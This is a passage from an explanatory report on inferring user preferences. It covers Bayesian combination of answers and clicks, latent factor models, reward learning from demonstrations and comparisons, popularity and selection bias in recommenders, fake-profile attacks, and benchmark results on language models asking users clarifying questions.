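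The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Joe starts at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1 in favour of A. His answer multiplies the odds by 4.5, because 90% of As and 20% of Bs like Q. His click multiplies them by 0.5. The result is 3.375 to 1, or a 77.1% probability of A, as before. It would be the same if he had clicked before answering. The response models determine how much an answer counts relative to a click, so nobody has to choose separate weights.

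Multiplying in this way requires conditional independence, which means that, given Joe's type, one piece of evidence must not help to predict another. Among people of type A, for instance, those who like Q must be just as likely to click on Y as those who don't.

The response model also has to fit the circumstances. If Joe clicked on Y only because it was first on the page, and both types click on whatever is first equally often, the click multiplies the odds by 1 and he remains 87.1% likely to be an A.

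### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the log contains five clicks on Y. If the service treats them as independent, it halves the odds five times, from 6.75 to about 0.21. The probability that Joe is an A falls to 17.4%, and the service switches its recommendation to Y, as it would have after three clicks.

But Joe may have pressed play only once, and autoplay may then have started four more trailers for the same film. In that case, all five entries reflect one decision, and the right probability is still 77.1%. Recommending Y would lower the expected rating by 1.62 points, and the service would recommend it with more confidence than it had before.

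Double counting can also enter through the prior. Suppose the service starts from members who resemble Joe, rather than all members, and picks them because they also clicked on Y. Only 43% of these members are As. If the service then updates on Joe's own click, the click counts twice, and the estimate falls to 27%. The prior has to come from data that doesn't include the evidence the service will update on.

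One fix is to treat a whole session as one observation and estimate how often each type produces a session like it. If autoplay continues equally often for both types, the four extra clicks don't change the estimate. A cruder fix is to raise each click's response model to a power below 1. With a power of one fifth, five clicks together count as much as one. That would give the clicks too little weight if Joe had come back to the trailer on five different days, so the designer still has to know roughly how closely the clicks are related.

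### Ratings and actions in one prediction

A latent factor model can combine answers and actions without calculating a posterior. Yehuda Koren did this in his 2008 paper *Factorization Meets the Neighborhood*. His model, known as SVD++, gives each film a second vector, which describes what choosing that film suggests about a person's taste. The prediction is

rating = baseline + match between the film's vector and [ user's own vector + (1/√n) × sum of the second vectors of the n films the user chose ].

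"Chose" can mean watched, bought or simply bothered to rate.

Suppose a new member has rated nothing. Their own vector is (0, 0), and the baseline for *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 = 4.2 stars. They have watched four dramas, each with a second vector of (0.3, −0.1). The sum is (1.2, −0.4), and dividing it by √4 gives (0.6, −0.2). *Titanic* has the vector (0.8, 0.4), so the match is 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.4 and the predicted rating is 4.2 + 0.4 = 4.6. When the member starts to rate films, the program learns their own vector from the ratings, and that vector corrects the guess based on viewing.

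The square root limits the effect of repeated evidence. Sixteen such dramas would shift the member's vector only twice as far as four would. RecSysWiki, a reference site for recommender research, lists this as one of the two most common weightings. The other, used for ratings, multiplies each film's second vector by how far the user's rating departs from their baseline. Neither weighting distinguishes sixteen dramas the member chose separately from sixteen that autoplay ran over a long weekend.

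Koren's paper also combined the two forms of collaborative filtering. *Netflix Prize Summary* (2011) explains that comparing neighbours is best at finding local links, such as the one between *X-Men* and *Spider-Man*, while latent factors are better at capturing overall tastes, such as a liking for horror. A later chapter by Koren and Bell presents implicit feedback (records of behaviour) as a way to make such models more accurate.

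The program fits all its vectors to known ratings, so an action affects the estimate only as far as it helps predict ratings. This keeps clicks from dominating the estimate, provided the ratings are reliable. However, the output is a single predicted rating, with no measure of its uncertainty.

### Demonstrations first, then questions

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) keep track of that uncertainty in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, where a robot has to learn how a person wants it to move. They model the person's utility as a weighted sum of features, such as the gripper's distance from its goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle. The robot has to learn the weights.

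The program starts with demonstrations, in which the person steers the robot through the task. It uses the noisily rational choice rule to turn these into initial probabilities for the weights. It then shows the person pairs of movements, asks which they prefer, and updates the probabilities after each answer. In most of the experiments, β was 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons, so the program assumed that people's demonstrations were much less reliable than their answers.

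Each question is the one with the highest information gain, which the researchers write in a form that shows why it suits people:

information gain = H(answer) − average over possible weights of H(answer, given those weights).

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's own uncertainty. Suppose a self-driving car has narrowed its passenger's preferred merging speed only to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether they prefer 24.9 or 25.1 splits the range in half, but no passenger could tell the difference, so the second term is nearly as large as the first and the question is almost useless. An older method selected questions only by how evenly balanced their answers were. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between two identical movements would have been rated a perfect question under that method.

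Bıyık and colleagues also argue that a system should use passive data before it asks questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but a program that already has it can choose better questions. This is certain for a single question. For a series, the proof also seems to require each question to be part of the best possible series, and they acknowledge that choosing one question at a time does not guarantee this. Still, in their simulations of four tasks, using one demonstration before 15 questions gave consistently better estimates than adding it afterwards, though the differences were small.

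Having a demonstration at all mattered much more. The table shows how many comparisons simulated users had to answer for the estimate to reach the same accuracy.

| Task | With one demonstration | With none |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Moving a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

For the robot arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, though still better than none. The arm is hard to steer well, and several poor demonstrations led the program to assign a higher probability to the wrong weights.

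Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways: with five demonstrations, and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. They judged that the robot did the task better after the mixed training, and they preferred that method. When trained only on demonstrations, the robot often gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, and sometimes it never reached for the goal. The program treated the five demonstrations as independent, but the same clumsy controls may have distorted all of them, much as one autoplay session can produce five clicks. Participants did not find the mixed method easier, partly because the program took about 45 seconds to produce each comparison.

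### One response model for many kinds of feedback

People give a robot many signals besides demonstrations and comparisons, such as pushing it away, switching it off or telling it to avoid the rug. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a designer can treat all of these signals as noisy choices. For each kind, the designer has to specify what else the person could have done and what each option means for the robot's behaviour.

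| Feedback | Options the person had | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two movements shown | The chosen movement is better |
| Demonstration | Every movement they could have shown | This one is among the best |
| Switching the robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | Stopping here is better than what the robot was about to do |
| "Avoid the rug" | Every instruction they could have given | Movements that avoid the rug are better on average than those that fit other instructions |
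| Praise or punishment | Praise or punish | The movement was better or worse than the person expected |

The same method works for a film service. If Joe stops a film after 20 minutes, he has chosen stopping over watching the rest. If the rest of the film is worth either one point less to him than stopping or one point more, the choice rule applies to his decision in the same way as to his choice between the thriller and the drama.

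Since every signal now has a response model of the same form, the joint posterior needs only their product:

P(all feedback | utilities) = product over signals i of e^(βᵢ × u(chosen option)) / [ Σ over options of e^(βᵢ × u(option)) ].

Each kind of feedback can have its own β, which sets how much that feedback counts. In the film example, doubling β has exactly the same effect as counting Joe's choice twice, so a designer who overestimates people's reliability gets the same false confidence as one who ignores autoplay. The formula again assumes the signals are conditionally independent.

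Jeon and colleagues also let the system request whichever kind of feedback had the highest expected information gain. They tested a version of this in small grid worlds, where a simulated person's preferences depended on the colours of the squares along a path. Across 50 different sets of preferences, demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons became better once only details remained. Using both gave more accurate estimates than demonstrations alone and took fewer steps than comparisons alone. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the test measured how much each kind of feedback can convey but not how well real people provide it.

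The kind of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected its movement instead, so they probably thought a correction wouldn't be enough. Likewise, pressing "do not recommend" takes more effort than scrolling past, and a system that treats the two alike loses some of what the user conveyed.

The main risk is that the system gets the list of options wrong, because it usually has to guess them and may not know, for example, that roadworks had closed the motorway. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong model of the person may infer worse preferences than a designer could have written by hand.

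### Estimates that users can correct

A person can't correct a latent factor model directly, because it consists of unlabelled numbers. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) label these numbers in *From Weights to Words*. A language model lists reasons why someone might pick one option over another and condenses them into about ten dimensions, which for films include emotional depth, action intensity and humour. The program then learns to score every film on each dimension.

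Each time a person chooses between two films, the program shows them what it would infer, such as that they love action films, and the person can accept or change this. It combines the choices and the corrections by finding the weights θ that minimise

− Σ over choices of log P(choice | θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖².

The first term is smaller when the weights fit the person's choices, using the noisily rational rule as the response model. The second favours small weights. The third pulls the estimate towards θ̄, the weights implied by what the person accepted or changed, and μ sets the strength of that pull. Minimising the whole expression gives the most probable weights if the person's statements provide the prior and their choices the evidence.

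This example uses a single dimension, action, and leaves out the second term. Joe chooses between four pairs of films that differ by one unit of action, and picks the film with more action three times. His choices alone give a best-fitting weight of 1.1. But he has told the program that he isn't into action films, which it records as a weight of −1. With μ = 1, his statement and his four choices cancel out, and the estimate is exactly 0. If he makes 40 choices in the same proportion, they outweigh his statement and the estimate rises to 0.86, though the statement still keeps it below 1.1.

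Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices and was assigned to one of three versions: no inferences shown, inferences they could accept or remove, or inferences they could move along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The table shows the percentage-point gain from each addition in predicting choices the program had not used.

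| Addition | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of the same number of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Accepting or removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 (no clear effect) |
| Moving inferences along the scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named dimensions made the largest difference, and they require no effort from the user. They act as a kind of prior from other people, since the language model learned from human writing which reasons are plausible. The gains in the last two rows are in addition to this. Corrections helped most when the program had only a few choices to learn from, and helped less as it got more.

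The gains also depend on the weight μ. The researchers set it to 2 in the live experiment, which turned out to be too high. For the table, they chose values afterwards by testing them on other participants, and these were nearly always between 0.01 and 1. A new application would need its own pilot study to set μ.

People who could accept or remove inferences about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, although it predicted their choices no better. One possible reason is double counting. The program draws an inference from a choice, the person accepts it, and the same choice then affects both the first term and the third. Accepting an inference adds some information, because it shows which of a film's qualities mattered, but it isn't a new observation. Moving an inference along the scale lets the person add information that wasn't in the choice.

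The accuracy figures are also biased towards behaviour, because they measure how well the program predicts choices. If someone picks action films out of habit but truthfully says they would like to watch fewer, their answer counts as a mistake.

### When words and actions disagree

A person's words and actions can seem to conflict even when both are accurate. In an example from *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a customer buys a product many times but comments that it is "slightly sweet for my taste". Both the purchases and the complaint are accurate if the product is worth 6 to them, its rivals are worth 5, and a less sweet version that the shop doesn't stock would be worth 8. A system that records only purchases will never suggest the less sweet version when it arrives. Similarly, someone who dislikes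 several horror films may object only to jump scares, but a recommender that doesn't read their comments will stop suggesting horror altogether. Zhang and colleagues argue from such cases that recommenders should use what people write, but their paper is a proposal and doesn't test a recommender that does this.

Other conflicts are real. For example, Joe's answer about Q suggests that he is an A, but his click on Y suggests that he is a B.

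The simplest policy is to trust one source. If the service uses only Joe's answer, it estimates an 87% chance that he is an A and recommends X. If it uses only his click, it estimates a 43% chance and recommends Y. This policy is right when the other source is worthless, but here the recommendation depends entirely on which source the designer picked.

A designer can instead give each source a fixed weight. Averaging the two estimates gives 65%, and the service recommends X. But averaging can understate the combined evidence when the sources agree. Suppose Joe had clicked on X, which As do twice as often as Bs. That click alone would make him 75% likely to be an A, and his answer alone makes it 87%. The average is 81%, so adding the click lowers the estimate even though it also suggests that Joe is an A. The joint posterior rises to 93%.

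*CUPID in the Model Zoo*, by Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), describes a more careful use of weights. Their program helps a person find a suitable language model. It shows the person two models' responses, asks which they prefer, and updates its probabilities about what they value. The person can also write a comment such as "I need a cheap model". The program adds a bonus to the scores of the models that fit, and caps the bonus according to how far apart the current scores are. The comment affects which models the person sees next but doesn't enter the program's probabilities as evidence. A misread comment can therefore do little damage, but the program also can't give a firm statement, such as a strict budget, more influence than a passing remark.

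A third policy is to model the errors in each source. Suppose that on half of his visits Joe pays attention and clicks on Y as often as others of his type would. On the other half, he has a 50% chance of clicking the first trailer by reflex, whatever his type. An A would then click on Y 40% of the time and a B 55%, so Joe's click still lowers the probability that he is an A, but only from 87% to 83%.

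Answers can be biased too. If Q is a prestigious film, 60% of Bs might claim to like it, rather than 20%. Joe's answer would then make him only 69% likely to be an A, and an attentive click on Y would lower this to 53%. The service would still recommend X, but only narrowly.

Modelling the bias uses the most information, and it is the only one of these policies that can give a source less weight where it is unreliable and more weight elsewhere. But the designer has to know the biases. If Joe asks for documentaries and watches comedies, the designer can't tell from more records of the same kind whether his requests or his viewing misrepresent his preferences.

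### One signal to trust

An anchor is a signal that the designer assumes is related in a particular way to what people value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used one in a model for Twitter, described in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They assumed that a user who clicks "See less often" on a tweet almost certainly doesn't value it, which let them work out how much every other action reveals about whether a user values a tweet.

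A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose users value half of all tweets and never click "See less often" on those. If they click it on 2% of all tweets, they must click it on 4% of the tweets they don't value. Suppose they also click it on 0.4% of the tweets they retweet. If the 4% rate for unvalued tweets applies here too, then 0.4 / 4 = 10% of retweeted tweets are unvalued and 90% are valued. If they click it on 1.6% of the tweets they open, the same calculation gives 40% unvalued and 60% valued. Retweeting a tweet is therefore better evidence that a user values it than opening it is, and the service has learned this without asking anyone what a retweet means.

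The full model relies on three assumptions:

- The anchor is informative about value, whatever else the user did with the tweet.
- It doesn't cause any of the other actions. This is plausible for a button that people usually press last.
- When someone does use it, it is equally strong evidence whatever they did beforehand.

The simplified version also assumes that people are equally likely to press the button on every tweet they don't value. If they were half as likely to press it on something they had already retweeted, perhaps out of embarrassment, the share of retweets they don't value would be 20% instead of 10%. The full model can allow for actions that affect how often people use the button, but it then requires an estimate of how common those actions are for valued and unvalued tweets. Milli and colleagues estimated this by comparing tweets shown at random with tweets chosen by the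 algorithm, assuming that the algorithm's selection contained more valued tweets. They describe this method as rough and say it needs care. An algorithm built to attract clicks will raise the number of clicks for reasons unrelated to value.

Their model also represents how actions depend on each other. For example, a user may have to click on a tweet before replying to it, so the model doesn't count the click and the reply as independent evidence. Engagement formulas that only add up weighted actions can't correct for this dependence.

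The researchers ran the model on data from millions of Twitter users. It ranked retweets as the strongest evidence of value, followed by replies and then clicks. They judged the model by qualitative checks. The order is plausible, but an increase in engagement couldn't have confirmed it, since they had built the model because engagement and value differ.

An anchor reduces the number of assumptions a designer must make about how behaviour relates to what people want, leaving a few that the designer can state and defend. It also partly defines value within the system. "See less often" captures annoyance, so a model anchored to it may rate a pleasant waste of time as highly as something the user would be glad to have read. A film service that anchored its model to whether people were glad the next morning that they had watched something would measure a different kind of value.

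The other designs also rely on a trusted signal, or anchor, though not all their creators use that word. Koren's model fits everything to ratings, and Wojtowicz and colleagues judged their predictions against choices. If the anchor is biased, as ratings are when people can see a predicted score, the model passes the bias on to everything it learns from the other sources.

### Another question or more observation?

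After his answer and one click, Joe is 77.1% likely to be an A. The service can ask him about another film that divides the types as Q does, or wait to see whether he clicks on Y again.

The question has an EVOI of 0.32 rating points, because a "no" would switch the recommendation to Y. Giving Joe one more chance to click has an EVOI of zero, since the service would recommend X whether or not he clicked. Two more chances are together worth 0.04 points, and it takes ten to match the question. If those ten chances don't inconvenience Joe and he doesn't need a recommendation today, waiting is better. If he wants a film tonight, the service should ask, provided that the inconvenience of answering is equivalent to less than 0.32 rating points.

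This comparison assumes that the ten occasions are independent. If they all occur in one session, or if Y is first on the page each time, they may provide little more evidence than a single occasion. Questions then have the greatest advantage, because the system can choose one that distinguishes between explanations when more clicks of the same kind can't. For example, it could ask Joe whether he meant to play the trailer. But a question about a film very similar to Q may also add little, since whatever distorted his first answer could distort the next.

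Behavioural data is easy to collect but takes time to accumulate, so a system should first use the record it already has, then ask about preferences the record leaves unclear.

Bıyık and colleagues also derive a stopping rule. The program subtracts the cost of each possible question from its information gain and stops when the result is negative even for the best question. They prove that, under their assumptions, asking a longer series of questions wouldn't be worth the cost on average either, because two questions together can't gain more information than the sum of what each would gain separately. This proof addresses one weakness of looking only one question ahead, but it doesn't apply to EVOI, as the Korean horror film example showed. The rule also counts information that can't change the decision, as in the musicals example.

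## When do other users' preferences mislead about this one?

The joint posterior starts from other users' data, so the first estimate for a person with unusual tastes is likely to be wrong. More evidence usually corrects it, but not if the system's model cannot represent such tastes. The data can also mislead because people choose what to rate and some profiles are fake.

### The pull toward the majority

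Suppose a film service wants to estimate how much each member likes musicals, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average is 5, and members' tastes vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. A member's rating of a single musical is only a rough guide to how much they like musicals in general, with a standard deviation of 2. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

estimate = (4 × 5 + n × the member's own average rating) / (4 + n),

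where n is the number of musicals the member has rated. The 4 is the ratio of the two variances, 2² / 1², so the general average counts as much as four of the member's own ratings.

Mia's liking for musicals is 8. If her ratings average 8, the estimate is 5.6 after one rating, 6.5 after four and 7.4 after 16.

Pooling is still better for almost everyone. After one rating, the average squared error is 4 using that rating alone and 0.8 using the formula. For Mia, the formula raises the expected squared error from 4 to 5.9. Only about 1.4% of members have tastes so far from the average that pooling makes their first estimate worse, and the average error doesn't show the harm to them.

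The service could use a wider prior, which assumes that tastes vary more. With a standard deviation of 2, the general average would count only as much as one rating. Mia's estimate after one rating of 8 would be 6.5, and her expected squared error would fall to 3.3. But the average error across all members would rise from 0.8 to 1.25. Asking Mia for more ratings would avoid that increase, but it would take up her time.

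Some formulas pull estimates toward the average no matter how many ratings a person gives. *When are recommender systems useful?* (2007) describes a prediction that mixes a personal forecast with everyone's average vote in fixed proportions. If the personal forecast had 70% of the weight, Mia's estimate would stop at 7.1.

### Tastes outside the model

Now suppose the service's model contains only types A and B, and Joe's 60% and 40% are the starting probabilities for every new member. As rate a certain film, W, 2 on average, and Bs rate it 1.5. The prediction for any member is

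expected rating of W = P(A) × 2 + P(B) × 1.5.

Mia would give W a 5. Her answers about other films can change only P(A) and P(B), and every weighted average of 2 and 1.5 lies between them, so the service would never predict a rating above 2, however many questions she answered. As she answered, it would probably become nearly certain of her type, so the EVOI of further questions would fall towards zero and it would stop asking.

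Asking Mia about W itself doesn't fix the model. Suppose 2% of As and 0.1% of Bs would give W a 5. Mia's 5 then multiplies the odds that she is an A by 20, from 1.5 to 30, which is a probability of 97%. Her rating was very unlikely for either type, which suggests that neither fits her, but the update misses this because it only compares the types in the model.

Treating people as mixtures of types, as Jin and Si did, doesn't remove the limit, because a blend of 2 and 1.5 is still at most 2. Latent factor models can make predictions beyond any group's average, but if two films have the same vector, the model must predict the same difference between their ratings for everyone, so it can't represent someone who loves one and hates the other. A reward model that gives each response a single score for all users can't represent disagreements between users either.

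A rare type is much less of a problem if the model includes it. Suppose 1% of members are type C. They give W a rating of 5, and they are four times as likely as anyone else to give each of Mia's answers. The table uses 2 as everyone else's rating of W.

| Answers | Probability that Mia is a C | Predicted rating of W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 39% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 72% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 91% | 4.7 |

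If only one member in 10,000 were a C, passing 50% would take seven answers instead of four. However, a myopic system may never ask the questions, because Mia's first answer raises the prediction for W only to about 2.1. That is too low to change the recommendation, so the first question has an EVOI of zero.

Adding more types also requires more data. If a type makes up 1% of 5,000 users, the program has only 50 people from whom to learn that type's ratings for the whole catalogue.

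Researchers call people like Mia "grey sheep". *Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* (2022), a literature review, defines them as users who don't consistently agree or disagree with any reference group. A service can detect them by adding a catch-all type that gives each of five possible ratings a 20% chance. If the known types give each of Mia's actual ratings only a 5% chance, each rating multiplies the odds of the catch-all type by four. If the probability of that type starts at 1%, it reaches 72% after four ratings. This indicates that the service's other predictions for her are unreliable, but not what she likes. An ordinary member who shares an account might also be classified this way and lose mostly good predictions.

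Once the service detects a grey sheep, it needs another source of information. *A session-based song recommendation approach involving user characterization* (2020) describes a method that finds such users by clustering and then bases recommendations on their own profiles. According to the paper, most remedies use attributes of the users or items. If Mia's favourites share a director, the service can suggest that director's other films even if no other member has her combination of tastes. But somebody has to describe every item, and the descriptions may leave out what she cares about.

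Some evidence suggests that richer descriptions help. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) tested a recommender that uses explanations of why a consumer might like a place. Its accuracy improved most for people whose ratings were far from each place's average.

### How much accuracy unusual users lose

In *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, Kowald (2025) divided the users in each of three datasets into three groups of 1,000 by how much they favoured popular items. The table compares the groups that favoured them most and least, under a standard recommendation method based on similar users. Popularity lift is how much more popular the recommended items were, on average, than the items already in the user's profile.

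| | Average rating error: niche tastes | Average rating error: popular tastes | Popularity lift: niche tastes | Popularity lift: popular tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (rated 1–5) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 64% | 20% |
| Anime (rated 1–10) | 1.37 | 1.31 | 74% | 8% |

The errors differed by less than a tenth of a point, but the recommendations were much further from what the niche users had chosen before. In the third dataset, on music, niche listeners again had the largest errors but not the largest popularity lift. Kowald suspects that the lift measure works poorly for music because it ignores how often people replay the same artist.

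Rankings can show much larger gaps. *BiCoRec* (2025) reports that a widely used model ranked a person's next choice in its top ten 4.9% of the time for users who preferred popular items and 0.3% of the time for those who preferred less popular ones. But the researchers classified each user by that same item, so the result mainly shows that unpopular items are hard to predict, which could be true even for people with ordinary tastes.

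In *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) sorted users by how much their choices overlapped with everyone else's. They scored each recommendation list from 0 to 1, with higher scores when items the user had chosen were near the top. On MovieLens data, a standard model scored 0.235 for the least typical fifth of users and 0.455 for the most typical fifth.

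Part of the gap came from when training stopped. Predictions for the most typical users were best after about 60 passes through the data, while those for the least typical needed nearly 300. A designer who stops training when predictions are best on average will tend to stop too early for unusual users.

Giving unusual users more weight in training raised the lowest group's score to 0.245 but reduced the highest group's to 0.453. Pan and colleagues instead combined several specialised models and adjusted the weights during training. This raised both scores, to 0.275 and 0.473, but most of the gap remained, and the system is more complicated to train.

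There may be more data on unusual tastes than their rarity suggests. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) found that a significant number of users with niche tastes are very active, and proposed giving these very active users more weight.

### Popularity bias

Popularity bias is a system's tendency to recommend popular items too often. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to weak evidence. Less popular titles have fewer viewers, so the system often has too little data to predict who would like them and recommends a hit instead.

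Better algorithms reduce this bias, but only for some titles. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, analysed a 60-day experiment with about 8.6 million subscribers. One group kept an old version of the recommender while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements shifted recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards the next 45%. The least popular half gained hardly anything. Viewing time rose by 0.37%. The experiment measured which titles benefited, so it doesn't directly show how people with niche tastes fared.

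In Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, popularity bias can drive niche users away. Their model has a majority group and a niche group. People visit more often after good recommendations and less often after bad ones, and the program keeps learning from whoever visits. If the two groups look similar enough to the program, there is a threshold for the majority's share of users above which the niche group tends to leave:

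threshold = v / (s + v).

Here v is the niche group's visit rate divided by the majority's, and s measures how similar the groups look. If s is 0.5 and both groups visit equally often, the threshold is 67%. If niche users start visiting half as often and s stays the same, the threshold falls to 50%, so a smaller majority can drive them away. Shashidhar and colleagues also found that niche listeners were disproportionately likely to leave in records from a commercial music service, though they may leave for other reasons too. They propose balancing the program's accuracy between the groups.

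Recommending fewer popular items to everyone can backfire. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) found that on three of their four datasets, including two of films, recommendations were already slightly less popular on average than the items users had chosen before. This conflicts with Kowald's results for films, but Schirmer and colleagues used a different algorithm, and they criticise popularity lift because a few very popular items can distort it.

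Reducing popularity by the same amount for everyone more than doubled the mismatch with users' tastes on two of the four datasets. Adjusting it up or down for each user reduced the mismatch by 4% to 16% across all four. This adjustment requires a record of how popular the person's past choices were, so it offers little to a new user. Users in these datasets averaged at least 144 recorded interactions.

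### Differences between demographic groups

A system can also serve one demographic group worse than another. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) tested a recommender built on a language model. When the prompt didn't mention gender, the share of users whose top ten recommendations contained the right item differed by 0.45 percentage points between the gender groups. When the researchers trained the model on gender-balanced data, the gap grew to 1.21 points and overall accuracy fell. But balancing the data by age narrowed the gap between age groups. One possible reason is that balancing the numbers of men and women doesn't guarantee a balanced range of tastes.

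Groups with equal average results can also contain subgroups with unequal results. Suppose a service satisfies 60% of young men and older women but only 40% of young women and older men. If the four subgroups are the same size, men and women both average 50%, and so do younger and older people.

Checking how well a system serves each combination of user traits requires many users. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) divided 620 MovieLens users by gender, age and occupation into 12 groups, which ranged from 279 people to two. A result for two people is very weak evidence of how well a system serves people like them.

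### Ratings people chose to give

Even a typical user can get bad predictions if the available ratings don't represent people's opinions. Say Joe dislikes horror. The service correctly finds 20 people with similar tastes, but 18 of them have avoided a certain horror film. The two who watched it are exceptions who love horror, and both rated it 5. If the service predicts Joe's rating from theirs, it will recommend the film to him.

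Most methods assume that ratings are missing at random, which roughly means that, given the ratings the system has, the chance that a rating is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) tested this with users of Yahoo's internet radio service. Of 5,400 people surveyed in 2006, about 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", 78% said so for songs they hated, and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

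Each person then rated ten songs chosen at random from a set of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. High ratings were far rarer for these songs than for the songs people had chosen to rate. In about 1,700 cases, someone rated a song they had also rated earlier, and the two ratings agreed well, so the difference wasn't due to people rating differently in the survey.

From these data, Marlin and colleagues estimated that people had rated 22.5% of the songs they would give a 5, but only 1.4% of those they would give a 1. At these rates, if 1,000 listeners would give a song a 5 and another 1,000 would give it a 1, the service would receive 225 fives and 14 ones. Their average is 4.8, although the true average is 3. Dividing each count by its response rate recovers the 1,000 listeners in each group.

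Their program builds these rates into its response model, so a missing rating also counts as evidence. If a listener was equally likely to give a song a 5 or a 1, a missing rating lowers the probability of a 5 from 50% to 44%. On the random songs, this reduced the average error from 1.21 to 0.71 points.

The correction depended on good estimates of the response rates. These came from 400 people who each rated ten random songs, and the researchers kept those ratings out of the main test. When the program estimated the rates partly from ordinary ratings, it improved much less, because it treated almost all the missing ratings as 2s. A good correction therefore requires some users to rate songs they didn't choose, though 4,000 such ratings were enough here.

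Detecting the problem also requires ratings of randomly chosen items. A standard test hides some of the existing ratings and checks how well the system predicts them, but people chose to give those ratings too. In the Yahoo experiment, adding user types to the uncorrected model improved its fit to the ordinary ratings but slightly worsened its predictions for random songs. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018) tested other corrections on Yahoo data of this kind, with 97.6% of the possible ratings missing.

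### Fake profiles

In a shilling attack, someone creates fake profiles to raise or lower the predictions for particular items. The profiles resemble those of ordinary users, so the system treats them as evidence about real people. In a service that recommends scientific papers, for example, researchers could mark their own papers as relevant and everyone else's as irrelevant. *Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* suggests that this may no longer be a major concern for paper recommenders, because most of them don't rely on collaborative filtering alone.

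Fake profiles distort predictions most for new users, because those predictions depend most on other people's data. If fake profiles raised the average liking for musicals from 5 to 6, the estimate for a user with no ratings would rise by 1 point, while the estimate for a user who had rated 16 musicals would rise by only 0.2.

A system can ignore ratings from groups of profiles that resemble each other more closely than real users normally do. But real fans of an obscure director may also give nearly identical ratings, so a strict filter could remove the people whose data would help the system recognise a rare taste. Giving less weight to new accounts limits the damage from fake ones, but genuine new members' ratings then take longer to count.

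## How well can an AI assistant infer what its user wants?

Collaborative filtering can recommend films because many people rate the same titles. An AI assistant writes something new each time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens, so two users will hardly ever judge the same reply. Collaborative filtering for an assistant therefore has to use features that can be compared across replies, such as how long, technical or reassuring they are.

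Which of these qualities matter depends on the task and the person. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask an assistant what to do about a headache. One is a marathon runner who wants fast relief before tomorrow's race, so ibuprofen is a good answer. The other is pregnant and should avoid ibuprofen. She won't mention her pregnancy because she doesn't know the drug can harm the fetus, so the assistant has to ask.

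The same person can also want different replies to the same question. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who wants precise medical terms when she is studying for an exam and plain language when she is ill. So an assistant that has worked with Alice for a year can still face a cold start when she brings it a new kind of task.

### Models that simply ask

Li and colleagues describe what a user wants from a reply as a preference profile. It lists the criteria the user cares about in that task, the value they want on each, and a weight for each. A reply's alignment with the profile is

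alignment = Σ over criteria of weight × score,

where each score, from 0 to 5, measures how closely the reply matches the value the user wants. Suppose Alice is ill and gives reassurance a weight of 0.7 and plain language a weight of 0.3. A warm reply full of jargon might score 5 and 1, for an alignment of 3.8. A cold reply in plain language might score 1 and 5, for an alignment of 2.2.

PrefDisco uses this measure to test whether language models can find out what a user wants. Li and colleagues took ten existing sets of test questions, in subjects from mathematics to social reasoning, and gave each question to simulated users with different hidden profiles. A language model played the users, who answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Each model under test replied in three conditions: with no information about the user, after asking up to five questions, and with the full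 profile. The score for asking is

100 × (alignment after asking − alignment of generic reply) / (alignment with full profile − alignment of generic reply).

A score of 100 means that asking questions worked as well as having the profile, while a negative score means the model would have done better without asking.

The researchers tested 21 models on ten tasks, and 61 of the 210 combinations (29%) had negative scores. Each score is an average over many conversations, so the 29% doesn't show what share of conversations went badly, although Bose and colleagues cite it as 29% of attempts. Six of the 61 scores were within one point of zero and could be noise. Five models, including Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini, had no negative scores. But no model scored above 40.3 on any task, so none gained even half of what it could have gained from knowing the profile.

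The models ranged from GPT-4o to o4-mini, from Gemini 1.5 to 2.5 and from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4. All are at least a year old, so the 29% may not apply to current models.

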